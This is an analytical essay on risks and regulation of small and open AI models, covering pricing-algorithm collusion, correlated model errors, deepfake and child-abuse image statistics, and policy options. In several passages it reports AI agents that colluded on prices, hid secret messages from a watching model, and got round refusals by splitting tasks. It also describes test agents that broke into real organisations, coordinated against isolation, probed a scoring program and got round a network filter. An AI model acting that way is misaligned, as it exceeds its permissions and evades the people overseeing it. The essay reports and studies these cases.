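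The trial may understate what chatbots can do for a determined person. Participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded a photograph of their work to the chatbot. In other ways the trial was easier than reality, because participants were given a laboratory and materials and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders with a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design.

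The chatbots in the trial were the best of mid-2025, and frontier models have improved a great deal since then. Small models have improved too, and if they still trail by roughly a year or less, one with test scores similar to those chatbots' may now run on a gaming graphics card. The trial is therefore probably a better guide to how much today's small models can help a beginner than to how much today's frontier models can, although similar test scores don't guarantee equally good advice in a laboratory.

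The study does not show what specialised tools can do for an expert, because its tasks did not require a biological design tool and its participants were beginners. To measure that, researchers would have to test whether trained biologists could use these tools to design something harmful that they could not design without them. A realistic version of that experiment could itself be dangerous.

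## How groups of simple systems behave

A pricing program or a weak chatbot can pass every test on its own and still do harm when it meets other systems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort these failures by the systems' goals:

- In miscoordination, systems with the same goal get in each other's way.
- In conflict, systems with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them at no cost to the others.
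- In collusion, systems cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as systems improve, because more capable systems are better at communicating and predicting each other. Greater ability may make conflict and collusion worse. If so, weak systems should be bad at both coordinating and colluding. Simple pricing programs are an exception, because they can collude.

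### How pricing programs come to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two firms each let a simple program set prices. Each program could choose among 15 prices and stored both firms' last prices. It also kept a table of 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 numbers, one for every combination of the two last prices and its own next price. Each number estimated the total future profit from choosing that next price after those last prices.

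After every period, the program updates the one number it has just used:

New value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value available next period)

The learning rate, α, sets how fast new experience replaces old. The discount factor, δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiments, makes later profits count slightly less than present ones. Computer scientists call this method Q-learning. The programs start by choosing prices at random, then increasingly choose the price with the highest value in the table.

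The programs earned 70–90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made compared with normal competition, even though nobody told them to cooperate and they exchanged no messages.

Prices stay high because cutting them stops being profitable. Suppose each firm earns 10 per period when both charge a high price and 6 when both charge a low one, and a firm that undercuts its rival earns 15. If the rival responds with two periods of low prices, the firm that undercut gains 5 immediately, then loses 4 in each of the next two periods. At a discount factor of 0.95, that loss is worth 4 × (0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 7.4, which is more than the gain of 5. The value for undercutting in the program's table therefore falls below the value for keeping the price high.

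Calvano and colleagues tested for this kind of retaliation by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both returned to high prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. When they removed the programs' memory or made them ignore future profits, prices stayed close to the competitive level. Retaliation is impossible or pointless under those conditions, so this result is good evidence that retaliation held prices up in the main experiments.

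With three firms, the programs' share of the cartel profit fell from 85% to 64%, and with four firms it fell to 56%.

The main objection is that the programs learn too slowly. In one typical setting, they needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 97 years with one price change an hour. Prices begin to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But each program had learned to coordinate with one particular partner. When the researchers gave the programs new partners, their share of the cartel profit dropped from 85% to about 20%, though they regained most of the loss in under a tenth of the original training time. The market was also much simpler than a real one, and both firms used the same kind of program.

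Each simulation took a few seconds of processor time. No compute threshold that left ordinary software alone could cover programs like these.

### Petrol prices in Germany

German petrol stations have been able to buy self-learning pricing software since about 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how the software affected their margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price.

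The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather (summarized in Clark and Ershov, 2023). A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

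Stations that buy such software may differ from the rest in other ways that affect profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since head offices often help to pay for new technology. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

The effect of adopting the software depended on local competition. Stations without a local competitor gained nothing, though they should have benefited too if the software had only predicted demand better. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted it, by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Where every station had adopted, stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. This resembles the retaliation in the simulations.

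However, the study does not show which software each station used. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one supplier, a2i Systems, spread widely in Germany. If rival stations bought the same program, the supplier may have coordinated their prices, which is different from separate programs learning to coordinate. The method also assumes that brands changed nothing else that affected margins at the same time.

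The estimates have also changed since the 2020 working paper, in which Assad put the two increases at 9% and 28%. Hammond and colleagues repeat those older figures. Clark and Ershov add that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so firms whose programs reach high prices without such an agreement may not be breaking the law.

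### Feedback loops and the flash crash

Programs can also push prices to levels that help nobody. Hammond and colleagues mention a case from 2011, when two sellers' programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out at the time that one program set its price at 0.998 times its rival's and the other at 1.27 times. Each rule makes some sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% per round.

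The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was a much larger feedback loop. US share indices had already fallen by over 4% that day when they dropped another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official report that September.

According to the regulators, a fund company had begun to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few traders wanted to keep what it was selling. In one 14-second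 period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover.

Critics dispute how much the fund mattered. CME Group, which runs the exchange, replied that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while it was selling, and that more than half of them went through while prices were rising. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, and said this had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation, but economists still disagree about his effect on prices that day.

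Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) studied the exchange's transaction records and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Testing any one of their programs that day would probably have revealed no fault.

None of these programs needed a language model. The five-second pause could work because these contracts traded on one exchange. A diffuse ecosystem of AI systems has no such central point, so a similar loop there would be harder to interrupt.

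### Groups of language models

Language models can settle on shared conventions without a leader. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Science Advances*, repeatedly paired agents from a larger group, had each pick a name from a list, and rewarded them if the names matched. The groups came to agree on one name, although no agent could see what the whole group was doing. A minority that kept choosing another name sometimes changed the convention. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show whether small models can do the same.

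Agents can fail to coordinate because they follow different conventions. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on US driving rules, under which cars move to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original model. The researchers chose the conflicting rules on purpose, but companies that each adapt a model to their own needs could create similar conflicts by accident.

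Sharing a limited resource is a common test of conflict. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100 tonnes. Five fishers can each take 10 tonnes a month forever. If each takes 15 tonnes instead, 25 tonnes remain. These grow to 50, and the fishers empty the lake the next month.

Piatti and colleagues (2024, described in Hammond and colleagues) tested 15 language models on fishing, grazing and pollution problems of this kind. Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Weaker models did worse. Piatti and colleagues attribute this mainly to those models' failure to work out how their actions would affect the group in the long run.

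Language models can collude on prices too. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave agents based on GPT-4 a pricing task similar to Calvano's. The agents soon set high prices without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

Stronger models were also better at hiding messages from a supervisor. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment in which one model had to send another a secret inside ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model watched for it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and Mixtral 8x7B 16%. The much older and smaller GPT-2 could not do it.

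In the fishing and secret-message tests, weaker language models were worse at cooperating, whether or not people wanted them to cooperate. The pricing programs are far simpler than any of these models, but they had one narrow task and hundreds of thousands of attempts at it. Low general ability is therefore little protection against collusion when the task is narrow and the system can practice it many times.

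Weak models can also do harm just by passing work along. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. At first, the model could answer about 96% of factual questions correctly from the text, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, a loss that would be easy to overlook in a test of a single rewrite.

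People may also combine a weak model with a strong one that would refuse the whole task. Jones and colleagues (2024) showed that someone can use a weak model without safeguards to break a harmful task into parts and send the hard but innocent-looking parts to a frontier model. The two models together completed the harmful tasks far more often than either did alone. The company running the frontier model can still see the requests, but each may look harmless.

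### Five checkers or one

People often use several AI systems, hoping that one will catch another's mistakes. That depends on the systems making different mistakes. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) developed the formal theory, using hiring as an example. If a scoring program judges applicants slightly better than any one company's own staff, each company has a reason to use it. But if they all do, an applicant whom the program underrates is rejected everywhere, whereas separate human judges might have disagreed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the result: a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would.

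The same applies to checking. Suppose five programs inspect files for malicious code, and each catches 80% of bad files and wrongly flags 5% of good ones.

| The five checkers | Bad file gets past all five | Majority catches a bad file | At least one flags a good file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.03% | 94% | 23% |
| Identical | 20% | 80% | 5% |
| Errors correlated at 0.68 | 14% | 85% | 11% |

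Five identical checkers are no better than one. If any one checker can raise the alarm, five independent checkers miss far fewer bad files, but they also produce more false alarms that someone has to deal with. The last row assumes that the checkers behave as a single checker 68% of the time and independently otherwise, which is enough to remove most of the benefit of using five.

The figure of 0.68 comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which measured how often copies of the same model got the same forecasting questions wrong. The correlation ranged from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral model. A standard formula converts a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth:

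N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

At a correlation of 0.68, ten agents are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth less than 1.5. In the experiment, a market of ten agents answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single agent. The difference is within the margin of error, but the experiment showed no visible benefit from using a group.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

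Buying from several companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Test data | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
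| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. The more varied errors of weak models are a modest point in favour of a world of many cheap systems, and they suggest that a small model could be useful as a second checker. If a strong model misses 10% of faults, a second copy would miss the same ones, but adding an independent weak model that misses 40% would reduce the combined miss rate to 4%. Real models are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller.

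Kim and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers. Each marker overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The overrating was often especially large for models from the marker's own company.

In another test, they simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the quarter of applicants that their language model ranked highest. If every employer had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all 20 had used the same model, 75% would have got none. The job was the same at every company, so some of those applicants may have been unsuited to it. Peng and Garg argue that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who get several offers can choose among them.

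Forecasts by frontier models seem even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events. But the paper defines an error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two people who independently give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors on every flip. Some of the correlation therefore comes from events being unpredictable rather than from a flaw the models share.

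Jo (2026) generalizes this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. To say that models agree too much, a researcher has to decide how often independent models would agree, and which models and questions to compare. Kim's figures have the same weakness because they use random guessing as the baseline, which is a low standard. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who answer independently pick the same ones. The measurements show that models often fail together, but not how much of this would disappear if companies built them in more varied ways.

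### A thousand models from one parent

Many small models are fine-tuned versions of an existing one. Fine-tuning may teach a model about a company's products or a patient's records but leave most of its other behaviour unchanged. If the original model misreads a certain pattern of characters or has learned something false, many of the models fine-tuned from it will probably have the same fault. Distillation can also pass on errors.

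In Kim's data from Hugging Face, two models with the same basic design gave the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models from the same company about 7 points more often. These effects are moderate, but closely related models can make nearly identical mistakes. Two Llama models, one of which appears to be a version of the other with vision added, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Model names don't always reveal this similarity. A Google model and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of their shared mistakes, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

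An attacker can exploit this similarity. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation in which a single doctored image spread from agent to agent, in networks of up to a million, and made each one ignore its safeguards. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, 20 steps would reach a million. A flaw that works on only one design would not spread to agents with other designs.

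A shared flaw makes trouble rarer but larger, as with disasters among many users of one model. Suppose a thousand hospitals each use their own fine-tuned model, and each model fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals have trouble on a given day, and the rest can help them. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, all thousand models fail on the same 1% of days, and no hospital has a working system to lend. But engineers who find the shared flaw can write one repair for everyone, if all thousand owners install it.

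### When variety protects

Using different systems protects against errors when the systems do the same job, make different mistakes, and someone compares their answers before anything irreversible happens. Tomašev and colleagues rely on this when they propose several layers of defence around networks of agents. They expect the defence to be robust only if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. Variety may be possible without using less accurate models. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning*, earlier research found that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

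The most reliable second opinion may come from something other than a language model. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 agents that build portfolios by different methods. The paper warns that if all the agents use the same language model, their apparent variety can turn into "a single hidden bet". It recommends mixing models from several developers with conventional programs that do not depend on a language model.

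In *AI in Government*, prue (2025) points out that most advanced AI runs on Nvidia's chips, so a fault in the chips' software could disable systems from several companies at once. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Department of Defense required critical electronics to have at least two manufacturers. prue proposes a similar rule for government AI, along with a mix of large general models and small specialised ones.

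Variety gives no such protection when each system acts alone. It can make the group less safe, because a user needs only one system to fail. If ten developers' models each refuse a dangerous request 90% of the time, and their refusals are independent, a person who tries all ten has a 65% chance of getting an answer. With ten identical models, the chance would be 10%.

Most owners of small models run them separately, and nobody compares the results. For these owners, each new model is another unchecked system. A careful organisation could use a new model to check others, but the check may be weak if the new model is a fine-tuned copy of an old one.

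## Harm and benefit observed in use

Most people who run small models do so separately and in private, so nobody has a full record of how the models are used. Researchers count what they can see from outside, such as downloads, servers open to the internet, illegal images and crimes that companies report. These counts give a rough idea of scale, but each leaves out a great deal.

### Downloads

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, had 13 million users and over 2 million models in March 2026 (Hugging Face, 2026). The most careful study of which models people download is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Four of the nine researchers work at Hugging Face, and they had the site's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day for each model and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads.

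That left 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads between them. About half of the downloads went to 2,875 models, or 0.3% of the total.

Most downloads are of very small models. In 2025 the median downloaded model had 406 million parameters, few enough to run on a phone. The mean was about 20 billion because some users download enormous models. Many popular models aren't chatbots. Among the 2,875 models, those that turn text into numbers for searching and sorting made up about a third of downloads, and those that write text made up only 22%.

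Download counts are a poor measure of use. One popular program for running models automatically downloads a small, outdated Meta model whenever its developers test their code, although hardly anyone uses that model. But a person who downloads a model once can use it for years, offer it to thousands of customers or pass on copies.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, more than Longpre and colleagues counted for all of Hugging Face in five years. Downloads have grown, but much of the difference may come from repeated downloads, which Longpre and colleagues removed from their count.

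### A few parents and many descendants

Counts of modified models vary just as much. Alibaba told Fortune that developers had made over 300,000 models from Qwen. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, which Constellation Research (2026) quotes, counted 151,448 Qwen-based models on Hugging Face's site, with roughly 200 more arriving every day, and 82,506 based on Google's models. The same report implies about 32,000 for Llama, although an earlier count had put modified versions of Llama above 80,000 by the end of 2024. The totals depend on what counts as a modified model, but in all of them a very large number of models are based on those of a few companies.

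Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family relationships among 1.86 million models. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. The family trees rely on what uploaders say about a model's origin, so they miss any parent an uploader didn't mention.

A developer's conditions often disappear when others modify its model. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of about 320,000 pairs of parent and child models and found a different licence in 15% of them. Most of these changes loosened the terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence forbids using the model to make pornography, but when modified versions of Gemma carry a different licence, it is usually a standard one with no such rule. A child model's description is also, on average, about half as long as its parent's. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly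 capable open-weight AI systems* discusses further risks, including that people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

### What the open servers could do

The SentinelLABS survey of computers running downloaded models with Ollama found that almost half were running models that can use tools, which means the models can run code or operate other software as well as write text. A group of about 5,000 capable machines was online 87% of the time.

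An outsider who finds such a machine can often use it for free, while the owner pays for the electricity. Spam sent through a computer on a home network may also appear to come from an ordinary household. SentinelLABS could not identify the type of network for almost a fifth of the machines, so their owners would be difficult to trace and warn.

However, the survey measured exposure and did not count crimes. The clearest sign of intent was a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules, which SentinelLABS found on at least 201 machines, or about one in 870. The real number is probably higher, because the researchers could see only the instructions that a machine revealed when they queried it. But someone might want an unrestricted model for fiction or security research. The survey also missed private machines, which may belong both to the most careful users and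 to criminals who know how to hide.

### Sexual images of real people

The clearest documented harm from small models is sexual imagery made of people without their consent. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion run on home computers, and a user can teach one to draw a particular person by training a small add-on file. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that this can be done with as few as 20 photographs, in as little as 15 minutes, on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

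The three researchers, all at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted such add-ons and other modified models on Civitai, a site for sharing image generators. They found 34,439 with the tag "Celebrity", which uploaders use for models that depict real people. Users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample of about 2,100 such models from Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women.

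These models came from 2,804 accounts. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while about half had uploaded only one. New uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open image generator, and reached almost 2,400 in December alone.

It is less clear how many of the models were for sexual images. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for. Hawkins and colleagues did not test the models, because generating the images would itself have been unethical. Their study measures the supply of models, excluding any shared privately, and nobody knows how many images people made with them.

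After the study came out, Civitai announced that it would remove all models of identifiable people, according to the Oxford Internet Institute (2025). Removal makes new copies harder to find but does not affect the copies people already have.

### Images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds and removes sexual images of children. Its analysts look at each item and decide whether it is illegal and whether AI made it. The 2025 total comes from the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026), and the number of videos comes from a second IWF announcement (2026). The reports from children come from Report Remove, a service the IWF runs with the helpline Childline that lets under-18s in the UK report sexual images of themselves.

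| | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made images and videos of realistic abuse | about 7,000 | 8,029 | – |
| Videos only | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Reports from under-18s who believed the image was fake | – | 397 | 420 |
| Such reports that analysts confirmed and acted on | – | 221 | 268 |

If the first two rows count items the same way, still images fell by about a third in 2025, and videos account for all the growth. Vigilance Security Magazine reports that 65% of the AI videos fell into the most serious category in UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

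The figures cover only what the analysts found, so they can rise because the charity searched harder, and they leave out images that offenders keep to themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* warns that one child may appear in many images, so the totals do not show the number of victims. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) points out that some of the images children reported may have been made with ordinary editing software.

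The figures also do not show which models made the images. Small open models are a likely source because, as Hawkins and colleagues note, hosted image generators usually have filters and a model on a home computer need not have any. But around the start of 2026, users of Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot on the social network X, also made large numbers of sexualised images of real women before the company restricted the feature. This abuse is therefore not unique to small models, although no company can switch off image generation on people's own computers.

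### Crimes that companies can see

Reports of fraud and hacking point towards closed models. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a September commentary from a British security think-tank, judges that most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models. It mentions three company reports from earlier in the year:

- In May, Google described criminals preparing to attack many targets through a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that they had used AI to develop the attack.
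- In June, Anthropic reported that people were increasingly using its models to write malicious software and steal passwords and data.
- In July, OpenAI said it had disrupted a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams and to impersonate the police.

AI companies wrote all three reports, which may explain much of the pattern, because these companies can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers. Scam victims also rarely learn which model wrote the messages.

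Most cases would probably involve closed models even if the records for open and closed models were equally good, because people use closed models more. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models account for 80% of use, though that figure almost certainly leaves out models run on private machines.

A simple calculation shows how much unequal detection could matter:

Documented cases = actual cases × chance that someone detects and reports each one

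Most documented crimes could involve closed models even if criminals used private models nine times as often. This would happen if companies reported one in ten crimes committed with closed models, and police or researchers reported one in a hundred committed with private ones. These rates are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones.

Bias in reporting is probably not the whole explanation. Closed models are more capable and need no setup, and a criminal whose account is closed can open another. Police can also find some traces of private use on the computers they seize. RUSI treats routine criminal use of highly capable open models as a future problem to prepare for, not a current one.

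### Frontier agents that broke into real systems

The most serious incidents of 2026 in which AI systems acted on their own came from frontier companies. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

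Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report says the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. OpenAI alone controlled every copy, so it could stop them all, but it took more than a week to realise that it needed to. Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its own investigation.

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, an agent that OpenAI was training got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

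These incidents are also easier to see than private misuse, because the companies had logs to examine and disclosed what they found. But the victim of a break-in can report it, whichever model was responsible. If small models had carried out an attack of this size on a well-known company, people would probably have heard about the attack, though perhaps not about the models. The lack of any known case is therefore better evidence about large break-ins than about fraud.

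The lack of recorded incidents is weaker evidence about what small models could do if people tried. Frontier companies deliberately give hacking tasks to hundreds of agents at once, and few owners of small models have a reason or the hardware to do so. AISI's tests also showed open models falling further behind on a long simulated attack than on short tasks. Either few attempts or lower ability would explain the lack of incidents.

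### Benefits that people have measured

Benefits are harder to count than crimes, because nobody files a report when a model works as intended. Download records give some hints. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was one that detects sexually explicit images. Websites probably use it to filter uploads, which would make small models part of the defence against such images as well as a source of them. As with the harmful models, download counts don't measure results, so they don't show how many images this model has caught.

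Low cost is one reason to choose a small or open model. Longpre and colleagues cite research estimating that open models cost a sixth as much to deploy as closed ones. The same research found that closed models earn 95% of the revenue. Most customers therefore pay more for a closed model, perhaps because it works better or saves them from running their own servers. The savings matter most to people who couldn't afford a closed model, but sales figures barely reflect this benefit.

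Privacy is another reason. A hospital that runs a model on its own computer doesn't have to send patients' records to another company, and the model keeps working when the internet connection fails. No survey shows how many people use models for this reason, because private use is hard to observe.

The best measurements in medicine are of specialised models. Programs that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays are useful where there are few radiologists, and some work without an internet connection. Qin and colleagues tested five of them on X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. All five did better than the radiologists in the study. If clinics had used the programs to choose who needed a laboratory test, they could have halved the number of tests and still found over 90% of cases. The researchers calculated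 this from X-rays that clinics had already taken, so the reduction in tests may be smaller in everyday use.

One of the largest studies of AI for general medical advice used a closed model. In 2025, OpenAI and the Kenyan company Penda Health reported on nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an assistant based on GPT-4o made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, but patients in the two groups did not report significantly different outcomes. OpenAI had an interest in the result. A small model with similar abilities might do the same work offline, but the study did not test one.

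Meta's open translation model NLLB-200 covers about 200 languages, many of which commercial services handle badly or not at all. Its developers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that Wikipedia's editors had used it for 3.8% of the translated articles they published. Editors later deleted only 0.13% of those articles, the lowest rate for any translation program in the comparison. The low rate is partly due to the editors, who correct translations before publishing them.

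Having many models does not guarantee that they cover many languages. Laufer and colleagues found that modified models usually list fewer languages than the models they are based on, and tend to shift towards English. Of the models that list any language, over 75% list English. Speakers of a neglected language can use open models to build what they need, but only if someone finds the data and does the work.

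### Frequency and severity

In the public record, harm linked to small models is frequent and affects one person at a time. Models that depict real people have been downloaded millions of times, and misuse of a person's image can harm them severely. Incidents with frontier agents are few, but one involved hundreds of agents and a company that millions of people rely on. This contrast is more reliable for sexual images and large break-ins than for fraud, because nobody can estimate how much fraud involves private models.

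Cheap systems have caused documented harm. The record is still consistent with the low-impact view, which concerns catastrophes, because no publicly known mass-casualty attack has depended on help from AI of any kind.

That absence is weak evidence, because catastrophes would be rare even if the risk were serious. Capable open-weight language models have been in wide circulation since LLaMA's parameters leaked in early 2023, about 3.6 years ago. If AI-assisted disasters happened at random at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in that time would be:

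e^(−3.6 × r)

| Disasters per year on average, r | Chance of none in 3.6 years |
|---|---|
| One every hundred years | 96% |
| One every ten years | 70% |
| One every two years | 17% |

The years without a disaster are evidence against a rate of one every two years, but they barely help us tell a rate of one a decade from one a century. The models of 2023 were also much weaker than today's small models, so the period relevant to current risks is even shorter. By contrast, a few years of records are more than enough to show that people commonly use image generators for abuse.

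## Measures that would reach small systems

The simplest way to bring small systems under the law would be to lower the compute thresholds, but many harmful uses take no more computation than ordinary work. By Puri's figures, a disinformation campaign can take about as many operations as predicting the structures of 559 proteins, so a limit on use that stopped the campaign would also stop the biologists. A limit on hardware would restrict legitimate users too. Puri measured the campaigns against a V100 and an Apple M2 Ultra, and US export controls cover neither. To keep such campaigns off the available machines, governments would have to control the sale of ordinary desktop computers.

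Lowering the training-compute threshold would work no better. AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, so a threshold that covered it would be 100,000 times lower than the EU's threshold for systemic risk and would also cover much university research. Some voice generators are even smaller than AlphaFold, including one with fewer than 10 million parameters that was used to make fakes in a test Puri cites. A new threshold also would not affect the copies that people already have.

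Other measures ignore computation and aim at the data, the developer, the use or the materials that an attacker needs.

### Rules for one field

Biology is the obvious field for separate rules, because small models are especially capable there. The revoked US order set a compute threshold for biological models, but the amount of compute used to train these models is a poor guide to what they can do. Some biosecurity researchers would restrict data instead. Most biological data would stay public, and scientists would apply for access to a narrow class of new results about dangerous pathogens.

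Restricting new biological data is aimed at experts who might use specialised tools to design something worse than nature has produced. Research funders, journals and database managers would have to carry it out. The measure suits the field because a shortage of good data seems to limit biological models more than a shortage of computing power does. But the evidence that it would work is indirect. It would make it harder to restore an ability that developers had left out of a model, as the developers of Evo 2 did, but nobody can withdraw the sequences that are already public.

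### Rules on developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that US law cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. The same rules would then apply to every model such a company builds, whatever its size.

The main example given for regulating companies rather than individual models is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training compute was almost certainly below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's vetoed bill. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. A rule that applied to the company would have covered both small models. It could also cover matters not tied to any one model, such as how staff protect secret training methods. Regulators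 would no longer have to decide whether a failed training run counts twice when the company restarts it.

Regulating companies that spend above a threshold would reach more small models than one might expect, because the most popular families come from large companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba. It would not reach the people who modify those models, and an American law has limited force over Alibaba. A developer that builds a capable model cheaply could also stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave narrow systems out of their proposal and note that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse images are already crimes. Their evidence comes from banking and insurance, where US law has long regulated companies because their products change quickly. No one has yet tested the approach on AI, though the revenue conditions in the California and New York laws are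 a step towards it.

### Bans on uses and duties on websites

From 2 December 2026, EU law will prohibit AI systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. The ban has no compute threshold, so it applies to even the smallest image generator. Companies that offer such systems must comply, and national authorities must find those that don't. The ban should remove many "nudify" apps from sale, but it will do less to stop people who run models at home.

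The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, targets the image instead of the AI system, so nobody has to find out which model made it. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including images made with AI, or to threaten to do so. Since May 2026, websites that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. But the victim usually has to discover the image first, and critics fear that websites will remove lawful material because 48 hours leaves little time to check a complaint. Both laws are too new to show whether they reduce abuse.

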